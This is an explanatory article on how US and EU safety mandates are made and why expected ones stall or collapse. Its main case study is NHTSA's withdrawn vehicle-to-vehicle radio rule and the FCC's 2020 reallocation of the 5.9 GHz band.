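# Why Expected Technology Safety Mandates Stall or Collapse

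## How a safety mandate is made and where it can fail

A safety mandate is a binding rule that requires a safety device, test or practice. American cars must have seat belts, airbags and rearview mirrors that meet federal standards, and similar rules govern aircraft, medicines and factories. A firm that ignores a mandate breaks the law, rather than just risking its reputation as it might by ignoring a voluntary commitment. Governments usually announce mandates years before they take effect because firms need time to design and test what the rule will require. Some mandates fail during that time. For example, the United States planned for years to require every new car to broadcast its position to nearby cars, but the rule never took effect.

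Whether a mandate succeeds depends partly on how many separate bodies must agree, or at least not object, before anyone has to comply. A stage at which one body can stop a rule on its own is called a veto point.

### From statute to final rule

Most American safety mandates are regulations. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power over some subject, and the agency writes the detailed rule, which then binds firms as firmly as the statute itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars, can start work because Congress orders a rule, because a carmaker or a safety group petitions for one, or on its own initiative after a study or a crash investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). (The Service is Congress's own nonpartisan research staff.)

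How easily a rule can be abandoned depends partly on who initiated it. If the agency acted on its own initiative, its next head can drop the project with little legal difficulty. If Congress ordered the rule, a court can compel the agency to act if it delays unreasonably, and the agency may lack the power to repeal the rule once it exists (Bowers and Sheffner 2021, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*). Congress can also stop a rule at any stage by forbidding the agency to spend money on it.

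An agency that faces an unfamiliar technology may begin with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an optional step that asks for data and opinions before the agency settles on a text and does not commit it to a rule. The agency then publishes the proposed rule and its legal authority in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The public typically gets at least 30 days to comment, and the agency must then answer the significant comments. This process can take a long time. NHTSA may receive hundreds of thousands of comments, and if it then changes the rule in a way the public could not reasonably have anticipated, it must publish a second notice and take comments again. A proposal that names one technology is therefore hard to adapt, because switching to a rival technology would probably require another round of comments. Until the agency issues a final rule, the proposal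 binds nobody, and the agency can revise it, leave it for years or withdraw it.

Agencies send their significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before they publish the proposal and again before they publish the final version. For the most expensive rules, the agency must include a cost-benefit analysis and show that the benefits justify the costs. OIRA reviews the analysis, collects other agencies' views and checks that the rule fits the president's policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). During this review, a president can stop a rule without a public vote, and other departments can object to it privately. Independent agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio frequencies, were not subject to this review until the Trump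 administration changed the practice in early 2025.

The final rule has an effective date and a compliance date. It becomes part of the law on the effective date, normally at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 for a "major" rule. Firms must start to obey it on the compliance date, which can be years later for equipment that they have to design into a product.

### What can happen to a final rule

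Anyone harmed by a final rule can usually challenge it in court. Judges can strike it down if the agency exceeded its statutory power, skipped a required procedure, violated the Constitution or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, which in practice means it failed to connect its evidence to its decision. The agency may postpone the rule's effective date while the case is pending if it can show that justice requires the delay.

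A change of president can also stall a mandate. Since 1981, incoming administrations have routinely told agencies to stop sending rules for publication, pull back those awaiting it, and consider a 60-day delay for published rules that have not yet taken effect. Vaeth (2025) passed on such an order in *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* on the first day of President Trump's second term. But courts treat suspending a published rule as amending it, so any long delay needs its own proposal and comment period. A repeal needs the same, along with reasons that address the old evidence and the "serious reliance interests" of those who had counted on the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025) puts the practical cutoff for withdrawing a rule at about one business day before publication. Under a 2022 appeals court ruling, an agency cannot simply take back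 a rule once the Federal Register office has put it on public display.

Congress can also cancel a new rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers can do so by passing a joint resolution, which goes to the president for signature or veto like any bill. These resolutions have an easier path through the Senate than most bills. Thirty senators can pull a resolution out of committee after 20 days, debate is limited, and a simple majority decides, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster (the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate). The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) also describes the drawbacks. Members have only 60 days to introduce a resolution, the House has no fast-track procedure, and each resolution must reject one whole rule, so Congress cannot use it to cancel only part of a rule.

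Presidents rarely sign resolutions cancelling their own administration's rules, so the Act matters most when a new president takes office. A rule that reaches Congress in roughly the last 60 working days of a session gets a new review period in the next one. In 2024 that window opened on August 16, and the Biden administration rushed out its most important rules before then. Congress used the Act to cancel one rule before 2017, 16 in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025.

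Cancellation under the Act goes further than repeal by an agency. The rule is treated as if it had never taken effect, courts may not review the cancellation (Hart-Curran, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, 2026), and the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorizes it. But any statute that ordered the rule stays in force, so an agency can be required to write a rule and barred from writing the obvious one. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes how this hurt campaign groups that had gone to court to force agencies to issue rules. Of the 13 rules that Congress cancelled by the usual route in 2025, five had court-ordered deadlines that fell inside the window. The groups lost their rules within months of getting them, and the agencies lost some of their freedom to try again.

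The window has become a less reliable guide to risk. Agencies never sent Congress many older decisions, such as guidance and land orders, because they did not consider them rules. If Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), now finds that such a decision was a rule, a new window opens. In April 2026 both chambers voted to cancel a mining moratorium more than three years old, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, could pass resolutions against the Trump administration's rules, but President Trump could veto them, as President Biden vetoed 11 in 2023 and 2024.

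A rule can therefore be "final" and still never bind anyone. An agency head may sign a rule that a successor withdraws before publication, and an unpublished rule has no legal force. Or the agency may publish the rule, postpone its effective date and repeal it during the delay. The Department of Agriculture delayed a December 2016 rule on livestock and meat markets twice, then repealed it in October 2017. Even after a rule takes full effect, its compliance date may be years away, and a court, Congress or a new administration can end it in the meantime. For some rules, the riskiest period came after the final rule was issued, and firms that stopped watching at that point would have missed it.

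### Bills and EU delegated acts

Sometimes a legislature writes the safety duty into law. A bill in Congress normally goes through a committee, which can decline to take it up, and then needs a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. Both chambers must pass identical text. Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026) records that in November 2026 the Senate replaced the text of an affordability and jobs bill with its own, so the House had to vote again before the president could sign it. The president may veto a bill, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber. Bills lapse if Congress has not finished with them by the end of its two-year term. State legislatures follow much the same path, with a governor in the president's place. Unlike an agency that repeals a final rule, those who block a bill do not have to justify their decision to a court.

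In the European Union, some technical rules take effect unless lawmakers object. The elected European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments sit, can pass a law that leaves technical details to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission fills them in through a delegated act, which may supplement or amend the "non-essential" parts of the law. The Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts* describes the steps. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from every member country, and then Parliament and the Council each have two months, usually extendable, to examine it. The act enters into force only if neither objects.

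Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority, which means 55 percent of the member countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Neither body can amend the act, and each must give reasons if it objects, as EU Monitor's *Procedure for delegated acts* explains. Either can also withdraw the Commission's delegated power.

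If nobody acts, a bill dies but a delegated act becomes law. An American rule is in between, because an agency has to work on it up to the final text, but it then takes effect unless somebody intervenes. One would therefore expect bills to fail quietly and delegated acts, if they fail at all, to fail in a public fight.

### Stall, collapse and the signs of expectation

An expected mandate is one that a law has ordered, an agency has formally proposed, or firms have begun investing to meet. A minister's speech is not enough. A mandate stalls when it stays officially alive but misses its dates by years. It collapses when, before firms have to comply, an agency withdraws it, a president or governor vetoes it, or a legislature votes it down or repeals it. It is weakened when it takes effect but covers fewer firms or products, or demands less, than people had expected. It is revived when a government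 brings it back after a collapse or a long stall. Revival is possible even after cancellation under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies have reissued two rules cancelled this way, the Labor Department in 2019 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, and in both cases a statute had required the rule.

Whether a mandate has stalled or collapsed depends partly on paperwork. An agency that has lost interest in a proposal can leave it pending for a decade, and the proposal counts as collapsed only when the agency formally withdraws it. The date of withdrawal may hardly matter to a firm deciding whether to keep an engineering team together. Repeal after the compliance date is different because by then firms have paid for the device and the public has had some use of it.

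The clearest evidence an outsider can check that people had grounds to expect a rule is a deadline in a statute, because Congress has then publicly ordered an agency to produce the rule by a certain day. Such a deadline is poor evidence that the rule would come on time, or at all. GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) found that NHTSA had finished only 6 of the 22 rules required by laws passed in 2012 and 2015. A published schedule is weaker evidence than a statutory deadline, because agencies set the dates themselves and face few consequences for missing them. US agencies list the rules they are working on, with target dates, in the online Unified Agenda, and a date that slips from one edition to the next is a usable measure of a stall.

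Money that firms spend in advance is harder to fake. A supplier that builds a production line or a carmaker that fits the equipment early has risked money on its belief that the rule will come. But firms seldom publish such figures, and those that do may be arguing for the rule or for compensation. A firm may also spend because it hopes to sell the device whether or not the law requires it. Early spending is most useful as a sign of expectation when its timing follows the rule's milestones.

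### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

A collection of abandoned mandates is a biased sample. People remember mandates because they collapsed and rarely notice the ones that took effect on schedule, so ten well-known failures are compatible with a failure rate of 5 percent or of 80 percent.

The Congressional Review Act offers a rare chance to measure how much a list of cancelled rules overstates the risk to late rules. Congress cancelled a record 22 rules in 2025. But The Regulatory Review found that Congress cancelled only two of the more than 100 major rules that the Biden administration had issued inside the exposed window without a court-supervised deadline. By the end of 2025, Congress had cancelled 42 rules in total, or about one in 2,600 of the more than 109,000 federal rules since 1996 that Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* reports. Most of those 109,000 were routine, so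 that ratio is weak evidence of how often ambitious safety rules are cancelled.

Even the count of two in 100 calls for caution. Richard Revesz, a co-author of the analysis, ran OIRA under President Biden and was in effect evaluating that office's work. OIRA also weighed the chance of cancellation before it let a late rule go forward, so the rules most likely to fail may never have entered the count. Nearly every tally also omits drafts that an agency drops before anyone outside hears of them. Case studies can still show how a mandate failed and which body stopped it. Measuring how often mandates fail requires a list drawn up before the outcomes were clear, such as every rule that Congress ordered in a single statute, and the outcome of each rule on it.

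## The US rule that would have made cars talk to each other

The proposed US rule would have required every new car and light truck to have a radio that broadcast the vehicle's position. Cars could have used broadcasts from nearby vehicles to warn their drivers of likely crashes. This technology is called vehicle-to-vehicle communication, or V2V. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the rulemaking in 2014, proposed the rule in January 2017 and withdrew it in November 2023.

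Firms had good reason to expect the mandate. The agency had published a full draft with dates, and most carmakers supported it. By then the government and the industry had spent over a decade and more than $1 billion developing and testing the radios, according to the broadcaster Michigan Public.

### What each car would have broadcast

NHTSA's proposed rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), set out a standard radio message called the Basic Safety Message. It contains the time and the car's latitude, longitude, elevation, speed, heading, acceleration and rate of turn. It also includes the car's positions over roughly the last 300 meters, its predicted path, the state of its lights and turn signals, and a flag for events such as hard braking. The agency set a tolerance for most of these items. Position had to be accurate to 1.5 meters, half the width of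 a traffic lane, so that a receiving car could work out which lane the sender was in. Speed had to be accurate to one kilometer per hour and time to one millisecond.

Each car would send this message ten times a second to every car within at least 300 meters. The cars would broadcast directly to one another on a shared channel, without going through a phone tower. Each car would shift its transmissions by a random few milliseconds to keep messages from colliding, and would send fewer of them in heavy traffic, because as many as 800 equipped cars might be in range at a large interchange. NHTSA chose 300 meters with head-on crashes in mind. Two cars heading toward each other, each at 60 miles an hour, cover that distance in about 5.6 seconds, which gives the computer time to detect the danger and the driver time to react.

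Cameras and radar detect only what is in their line of sight, but a radio signal spreads in every direction and can reach a car behind a truck or a building. If two cars approach a blind crossing at right angles, each 60 meters away and traveling at 20 meters a second (about 45 miles an hour), they will reach it together in three seconds. Each car's computer can calculate this from the position, speed and heading that the other car sends by radio, and warn its driver at once. It then gets about 30 more messages to check the prediction before the cars would meet.

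NHTSA called this warning Intersection Movement Assist. Another, Left Turn Assist, warns a driver who is about to turn across the path of an oncoming car. The prototypes gave the second warning only when the turn signal was on, and many drivers do not signal in a lane marked for turning. The radios' range shrinks in cities, where blind corners are common, and the cars relied on GPS, which works poorly in tunnels and among tall buildings.

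A false message could make a driver brake for a car that does not exist. The agency therefore proposed that each car attach a digital signature to its messages, a code that only a device with the right secret key can produce. The receiving car would check the signature against a certificate from a trusted authority to confirm that an enrolled device had sent the message and that nobody had altered it. To make tracking harder, the messages would leave out the owner's name and the vehicle identification number, and each car would change its certificate and temporary ID every five minutes.

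A signature identifies the system that sent a message but does not verify that the contents are true. The Automotive Safety Council, an association of safety-equipment makers, told the agency that an attacker could feed false sensor data to a genuine device, which would then sign it.

The rule also depended on an authority to issue the certificates, which did not yet exist and which NHTSA did not expect to establish, fund or operate. When the agency asked in late 2014 who might do so, 21 organizations replied, and about 11 were interested in running at least part of it. A common view among the rest was that the federal government should take the lead and protect participating companies from liability.

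### Why a mandate seemed necessary

A V2V radio can help its owner avoid a crash only if the other car has one too. If a fifth of all cars have the radio, and they are spread evenly, the chance that both cars in an encounter have it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If half of all cars have it, the chance is 25 percent. About 71 percent of cars need the radio before both cars have it in half of all encounters. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a device is more useful to each owner when more people have it.

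The first buyers of V2V radios get the worst deal. When one car in a hundred has the radio, a buyer pays full price for protection in 1 percent of encounters. In those encounters the radio also protects the other driver, so the buyer receives only about half of the safety the purchase creates. Buyers who think only of their own safety will therefore buy too few radios, even if they understand the technology perfectly. In a survey of more than 1,500 people for NHTSA, about half wanted V2V in their next car, but 78 percent were willing to pay less than $200 for it.

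Carmakers face the same problem. NHTSA argued in its 2014 notice that no single manufacturer had an incentive to build cars that could communicate if no other cars could. Some commenters preferred an "if-equipped" standard, which would set the message format for any carmaker that chose to install the radio but would not require anyone to install it. The agency rejected this option in 2017, though it invited further comment. It reasoned that carmakers usually put new equipment in their expensive models first, which would leave too few equipped cars on the road to make developing the warnings worthwhile.

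The network effect also makes the radios less useful if firms choose their own technology. If half of all cars have one kind of radio and half have another that cannot communicate with it, two cars that meet will have matching radios only 50 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.25). A single standard doubles the coverage for the same money, but if the government picks the wrong one, every carmaker is stuck with it.

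### From the Ann Arbor test to the proposed rule

The research behind the rule ended with a large road test. From August 2012 to February 2014, the University of Michigan ran about 2,800 equipped cars, trucks and buses on the streets of Ann Arbor for the Department of Transportation. Some vehicles could warn their drivers, and others could only broadcast messages. The warnings came in the dangerous situations they were designed for, and devices from different makers could read one another's messages. The project teams had to write additional protocols to get this far, because the existing industry standards left so much open to interpretation. The test was designed mainly to find out whether the system worked, and only secondarily how well, so it gave weak evidence of how many crashes V2V would prevent.

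The advance notice, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2014), followed on August 20, 2014. In it, the agency asked the public 57 questions, some of which anticipated later disputes over the rule. It noted that governments that intervene in such markets "may choose the wrong technology or standard" and asked whether a mandate might crowd out better ideas. It also asked whether cell phone technology could do the job instead, and whether it had to count the value of other uses of the radio band, given that a different agency controlled it.

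More than 900 comments arrived. Carmakers generally supported the project, and many agreed that some requirement was necessary. They also asked the federal government to set up the security system and preserve the radio band for car safety. Wi-Fi companies wanted to share the band. Privacy groups worried about tracking, and many individuals feared that the radio signals would harm their health.

The government reserved the band in 1999 and announced the proposal on December 13, 2016. Transport Topics' *V2V Proposal Travels Winding Road* called the years in between a "great stagnation." The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on January 12, 2017, eight days before President Trump took office. It assumed a final rule in 2019 and would have required the radio in half of new cars and light trucks in 2021, three quarters in 2022 and all of them in 2023.

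Two of the agency's choices made the proposal weaker than it looked. First, it required the radio but none of the warnings. NHTSA did not yet have the test procedures to regulate warnings, and it expected carmakers to add them voluntarily because they would cost little once the radio was installed. Second, the agency based the proposal on one radio technology, dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), which derives from Wi-Fi. Carmakers could use another technology only if it could exchange messages with DSRC radios. In practice, this excluded the only serious competitor, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), which emerged soon afterwards and cannot communicate with DSRC radios.

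### The estimates and the missing cost

NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost $135 to $301 per new vehicle, or $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion a year, by its 30th year. The range was wide mainly because the agency did not know whether a car would need one radio or two. In its 2014 research report, the agency had estimated a higher cost of about $341 to $350 per vehicle in 2020 for the equipment and supporting communications.

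The agency counted benefits only from the two warnings about crossing and turning traffic, because it considered these the ones that cameras and radar could not provide. It expected that in 2051, with the radio in nearly every car, the two warnings would prevent 425,000 to 595,000 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives. It valued that year's benefits, including fewer injuries and less property damage, at $53 billion to $71 billion. The agency counted about 2,480 deaths a year in the kinds of crash that the warnings address, so it was assuming they would prevent roughly 40 to 50 percent of those deaths, which is a lot to expect from a system that relies on drivers to react in time.

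The costs would start with the first equipped car, but the benefits would grow with the square of the share of cars equipped. NHTSA expected total benefits to overtake total costs between 2029 and 2032, or five or six years later in its most pessimistic scenario. The government would have had to defend the rule for a long time, through at least two presidential elections between the first compliance date and the year the rule paid for itself.

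*Regulation Review*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, described the proposal as a $100 billion regulation. At the yearly costs the agency estimated, reaching that total would take 20 to 45 years. The total sounds alarming mainly because it leaves out the benefits, which the agency estimated at more than $50 billion for 2051 alone.

A more serious criticism was that the agency did not count the opportunity cost of the radio spectrum the rule needed, which other industries also wanted. This cost is the value of the spectrum's best other use. NHTSA left it out "due to uncertainty" and promised to include it in the final analysis, which never came. Brattle (2016), a consulting firm, had already criticized the agency's earlier analysis for the same omission and for not asking whether the cars could share the band with Wi-Fi.

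ITS America, which represents the connected-transport industry, replied in ITS Digest's *Performance-Based Standards Needed for V2V Communication* that "spectrum is not, however, a regulatory compliance cost." That is correct in accounting terms, since no carmaker would have paid for the band, but a cost-benefit analysis is supposed to count costs to everyone. A better defense would have been that the government had reserved the band for transport in 1999, so the rule would not have taken it from anyone. The spectrum was a cost of the rule only if the government would otherwise have released it for Wi-Fi. In 2020 it did release more than half of the band, which suggests that the analysis had left out a real cost.

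### Shelved in 2017, withdrawn in 2023

In November 2017 Michigan Public reported that the Trump administration had quietly set the rule aside. Its sources were four unnamed auto industry officials, two who had spoken with White House and Transportation Department officials and two whose organizations had. The industry mostly wanted the rule, so these officials had a motive to raise the alarm. But the White House budget office had publicly moved the rule from its list of regulations under active consideration to its long-term agenda.

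The Transportation Department responded by forwarding a statement from NHTSA that did not quite deny the report. The agency said it was still reviewing more than 460 comments and had made no final decision. Both accounts could be true, because an administration can stop work on a proposal without making a final decision. The industry officials also said that people above NHTSA were making the decisions.

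Carmakers could still install the radios voluntarily, and a few tried. General Motors had put V2V in one model, the Cadillac CTS sedan. Because no other model on American roads had it as standard, a CTS could exchange warnings with little besides another CTS. If one car in a thousand had the radio, both cars would have it in only one encounter in a million. Toyota, which already sold V2V cars in Japan, announced in April 2018 that it would start installing DSRC in its American cars in 2021. In April 2019 it halted the plan, saying that it needed more commitment from other carmakers and more federal support for keeping the band. NHTSA had predicted in 2014 that the first carmakers to install the radios would have to pay for them before enough other cars had them to make them useful.

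European carmakers disagreed about which radio technology cars should use to communicate. Volkswagen planned to put V2V in cars in Europe from 2019, but some others thought it might be better to wait for 5G, the next generation of cellular technology.

The proposal remained pending for six more years, until NHTSA withdrew it on November 20, 2023, in a Federal Register notice (2023). NHTSA had received 492 comments. More than 100 came from organizations, most of which broadly supported a mandate. More than 350 came from individuals, most of whom worried about hacking, privacy or sensitivity to electromagnetic fields. About 20 automotive organizations had also commented on proposals to share the band, and they generally agreed that NHTSA would have to revisit the mandate if the rules for the band changed.

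By 2023, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had reassigned most of the band to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and required most of the remainder to switch from DSRC to C-V2X. The notice cited these changes and the arrival of C-V2X as its reasons. NHTSA and the department still wrote that V2V and related technologies held "tremendous promise" for safety and that the comments supported this view. But the agency concluded that it could not reasonably revise the proposal and would need significant analysis before deciding whether any V2V standard was appropriate. All of the proposal's technical requirements assumed DSRC, so a rule for C-V2X would have meant starting again.

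### Did party politics kill the rule?

The 2017 events fit fairly well with the simplest explanation, that Democrats proposed the rule and Republicans killed it. According to the industry officials, the new administration was wary of imposing costly mandates, and President Trump had made cutting regulation one of his guiding principles. Most carmakers supported the rule, so the administration could not have been acting only to spare them the cost.

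The rest of the history fits less well. The Obama administration announced the rulemaking in early 2014 but did not publish a proposal until its last weeks. Deborah Hersman, who led the National Safety Council, a congressionally chartered advocacy group, criticized the Trump administration for giving up on the mandate but also blamed its predecessor for waiting years. In February 2013, under President Obama, the FCC had already proposed letting Wi-Fi use the band. President Biden's Transportation Department formally withdrew the rule almost three years after he took office.

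A defender of the partisan explanation could reply that the Biden administration had little left to save, and would be partly right. The FCC reassigned the band in November 2020, two months before Trump left office, and a mandate for DSRC made no sense once DSRC had lost its place in the band. On this view, the 2023 notice only recorded damage that Republicans had already done. If NHTSA had issued a final rule in 2019 as planned, the FCC would have found it much harder to take the band a year later.

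But that argument shows that timing mattered more than which party was in power. The FCC could take the band because so few cars were using it 21 years after the reservation, and presidents of both parties had governed during that time. The Michigan Public report also attributed the shelving to strong resistance from cable and technology companies, which wanted the spectrum whoever was president. NHTSA had no power over the band and said in its proposal that it deferred to the FCC on such questions. The change of president probably explains why the rule stopped in 2017, but not why nobody revived it.

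### Did the rule deserve to die?

Supporters of the mandate thought each year of waiting meant more deaths. "The longer we wait, the more people die," Kirk Steudle, who headed Michigan's transportation department, said in 2017.

NHTSA's figures allow a rough estimate of how many. The estimate assumes that the phase-in began in 2021, as NHTSA had scheduled, that new vehicles replace 6 percent of the fleet each year, that equipped cars are spread evenly, and that all of them have both warnings from the start. It also assumes that the lives saved are proportional to the encounters covered, and that a fully equipped fleet saves 955 to 1,321 lives a year. These assumptions give the following result.

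| Year | New cars with the radio | All cars with the radio (mid-year) | Encounters covered | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50% | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 2022 | 75% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 3–4 |
| 2023 | 100% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 11–15 |
| 2024 | 100% | 16.5% | 2.7% | 26–36 |
| 2025 | 100% | 22.5% | 5.1% | 48–67 |
| 2026 | 100% | 28.5% | 8.1% | 78–107 |

The total by the end of 2026 is about 165 to 230 lives saved. This is probably too high, because NHTSA expected carmakers to add the warnings gradually. It could be too low if carmakers had also added other warnings, such as for hard braking further ahead. The biggest uncertainty is how well the warnings work. The agency's 2014 report estimated that the same two warnings would save 49 to 1,083 lives a year once the whole fleet had the radio. With the lowest figure, the total through 2026 falls below ten.

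Most of the deaths resulting from delay would come later. Each year of delay pushes the whole schedule back by a year, so in the long run it loses one year of savings at full deployment, or roughly 1,000 lives on the agency's estimates. A ten-year delay would eventually lead to about 9,500 to 13,000 more deaths, around nine tenths of them after 2030. This holds only if nothing else prevents the same crashes in the meantime, which was one of the main points in dispute. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, argued that cameras and radar might improve so much while V2V was spreading that V2V's added benefit would be hard to measure. NHTSA replied that the technologies were complementary. It had a good point about blind corners, since even a better camera cannot detect a car behind a building. But automatic braking could still make some of those crashes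 less severe, and the agency's estimates for 2051 depended on guesses about what cars would be able to do 35 years later.

Critics of the mandate thought it would lock in the wrong technology. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a pro-market think tank, argued in *CEI Comments to NHTSA on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications* that the agency had not adequately considered alternatives to DSRC. The Automotive Safety Council, which saw advantages in V2V, warned that DSRC might be obsolete before the system achieved its safety goals, and suggested that installing proven stand-alone technologies first might be better. Cars stay on the road for many years, and a software update cannot always turn one kind of radio into another. If a better radio had appeared after the government required DSRC, regulators would have had to choose between keeping the old one and splitting the network.

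A rival did appear, and the FCC chose it, which fits the critics' prediction. But DSRC lost partly because the mandate never came, so its defeat is weak evidence that the mandate would have failed. NHTSA's cost figures imply sales of about 16 million new vehicles a year, so its schedule would have put DSRC in some 36 million cars by the end of 2023. The FCC would probably not have banned a radio that so many cars were using for safety, and carmakers would have had much less reason to develop an incompatible one.

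The better argument against the rule is that NHTSA was asking the public to pay for a radio before it had measured the benefits well, counted the value of the spectrum the radio would use, or worked out how to test the warnings that were supposed to save lives. The better argument for the rule is that no other technology was ready. NHTSA had concluded in 2017 that DSRC was the only mature technology fast enough for the job. When it withdrew the rule almost seven years later, the Transportation Department was still researching whether and how C-V2X could support safety-critical uses.

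## How the radio band reserved for car safety was taken back

NHTSA could require carmakers to install V2V radios, but the FCC controlled the frequencies they would use, because it regulates all non-federal use of the American airwaves. The V2V rule therefore also needed the FCC to protect those channels for the decades it would take the radios to spread through the fleet. The FCC had reserved the 5.9 GHz band for this purpose in 1999, but not permanently, and in 2020 it took back 60 percent of it.

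### An almost empty band

In 1998 Congress passed a highway law, the Transportation Equity Act for the 21st Century, that gave the FCC until January 1, 2000 to consider, in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation, how much spectrum intelligent transportation systems needed. These systems use radios, sensors and software to make roads safer or less congested. In October 1999 the FCC responded by setting aside 75 megahertz, from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz.

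Carmakers could make little use of the band at first. The FCC delayed its licensing rules until 2003 while the Transportation Department and the industry worked out standards. Satellite companies already used the band, and the transport industry did not reach an agreement with them until 2008, according to GAO's *Connected Vehicles* (2022). By then, nine of the 21 years between the band's reservation and the FCC's decision to shrink it had passed.

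The plan divided the band into seven channels of 10 megahertz, with 5 megahertz spare. Cars would send their safety messages on one channel, and a control channel would announce services on the others, such as maps, toll collection and advertising. The safety messages that NHTSA wanted to make compulsory therefore needed 10 or 20 of the 75 megahertz, which later became one of the best arguments for cutting the reservation.

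Meanwhile, Wi-Fi was running short of spectrum. It operates on unlicensed frequencies, which anyone may use without a permit as long as the device stays within power limits and does not interfere with licensed users. Routers already used the frequencies just below 5.850 GHz. Adding the lower part of the car band would give them a continuous channel 160 megahertz wide, which could carry more data per second than a narrower one.

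After the FCC proposed sharing the band in 2013, the chipmaker Qualcomm suggested letting Wi-Fi into the lower 45 megahertz and keeping the upper 30 for car safety alone. Cisco, which makes network equipment, wanted Wi-Fi to use the whole band, with routers detecting car radios and avoiding interference with them. The FCC planned three phases of tests to see whether cars and routers could share the band, but completed only one. For seven years after the proposal, anyone considering building car radios did not know how much of the band would be left.

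The car industry also stopped agreeing on which radio to use. A newer radio, C-V2X, emerged in 2017, the year NHTSA published a proposal written around DSRC. C-V2X is derived from the 4G phone standard, but in the reserved band cars still send messages directly to one another, not through a phone tower. Most big carmakers had worked on DSRC, and some, including Ford and BMW, also researched C-V2X. 5GAA, the trade association for C-V2X, later sided with the FCC in court.

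### What the reservation cost

The opportunity cost of the spectrum can decide whether a mandate is worth having. Suppose a V2V mandate would bring safety benefits worth $300 billion more than the radios cost. If Wi-Fi in the same band would be worth $200 billion, the country gains $100 billion by reserving the band for cars. If Wi-Fi would be worth $400 billion, the country loses $100 billion, even if NHTSA estimated every safety benefit correctly. If cars and routers can share the band without harmful interference, the country gets both benefits.

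The Brattle study that criticized NHTSA for ignoring this cost also tried to measure it. *The Economic Costs and Benefits of a Federal Mandate* (Bazelon and Figurelli, 2016) compared having no mandate with two alternatives, a mandate that kept all 75 megahertz for cars and one that used Qualcomm's plan.

| Net benefit, in billions of dollars | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate, cars have the whole band | −140 | 442 |
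| Mandate, Wi-Fi shares the lower 45 megahertz | 191 | 744 |
| Gain from sharing | 166 | 603 |

The extremes in each row can come from different sets of assumptions, so the rows do not subtract neatly.

The cable industry's trade association commissioned the study with support from Comcast. Cable companies sell home internet service that customers mostly use over Wi-Fi. Even so, the mandate was worth at least $191 billion under every set of assumptions in the study, provided the band was shared. The cable companies' economists were arguing against exclusive use of the band, and a mandate that needed only 30 megahertz would have passed their test.

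The ranges are wide partly because Bazelon and Figurelli made their estimates first with NHTSA's assumptions and then with their own. In their own, they assumed that other safety technology would keep improving without V2V, leaving fewer crashes for the radios to prevent. They also allowed for radios that break or fail to communicate. Field trials had found DSRC reliable only up to about 51 meters for a message of typical size, far short of NHTSA's 300. With these changes the net benefit fell sharply, and in some cases the mandate with exclusive use became a loss.

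The band's value for Wi-Fi is just as uncertain. Nobody buys or sells unlicensed spectrum, so it has no market price, and the economists had to estimate how congested home networks would become without the extra channels. Their estimate depended on the 5.9 GHz band being the only way to get a continuous 160-megahertz channel. In April 2020 the FCC made up to 1,200 megahertz in the neighboring 6 GHz band available to unlicensed devices, which must have made another 45 megahertz at 5.9 GHz less valuable.

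The FCC's later estimate suggests that the high end of Brattle's range for the gain from sharing was too high. The FCC put the gain from the 45 megahertz at about $17.2 billion over the three years from 2023 to 2025. If that yearly rate continued forever, the gain would be worth about $190 billion today at a 3 percent discount rate, or about $80 billion at 7 percent. The first figure is near the bottom of Brattle's range and the second is well below it, though the value of Wi-Fi could grow.

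The study also assumed that sharing would cost nothing in safety. The Transportation Department disagreed, and the dispute moved to the FCC.

### The 2020 order

In December 2019 the FCC gave up on sharing the band and proposed to split it along the line Qualcomm had drawn. It adopted the plan on November 18, 2020. Unlicensed devices got the lower 45 megahertz, at first only indoors, and vehicles had a year to leave it. Vehicles kept the upper 30 megahertz but had to switch from DSRC to C-V2X. The order passed without dissent, with the three Republican commissioners approving and the two Democrats concurring (FCC, 2020).

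The FCC's main reason was that the industry had barely used the band. In its order, *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2021), it wrote that supporters of the reservation had made the same arguments for years "with no discernable change in the marketplace." It also said that cameras, radar and other sensors already did some of what DSRC was supposed to do, and that the pandemic had made home Wi-Fi more important. Much existing Wi-Fi equipment could start using the 45 megahertz after a software update, which the FCC said was not possible in any other band. This was its best response to the argument that Wi-Fi no longer needed the car band after the 6 GHz decision.

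The FCC said that no commercially marketed vehicle used the band for safety. At best, that was true only of cars on sale in 2020, because General Motors had built about 25,000 Cadillacs with DSRC between 2017 and 2019. Those Cadillacs were only about one in 10,000 cars in the United States.

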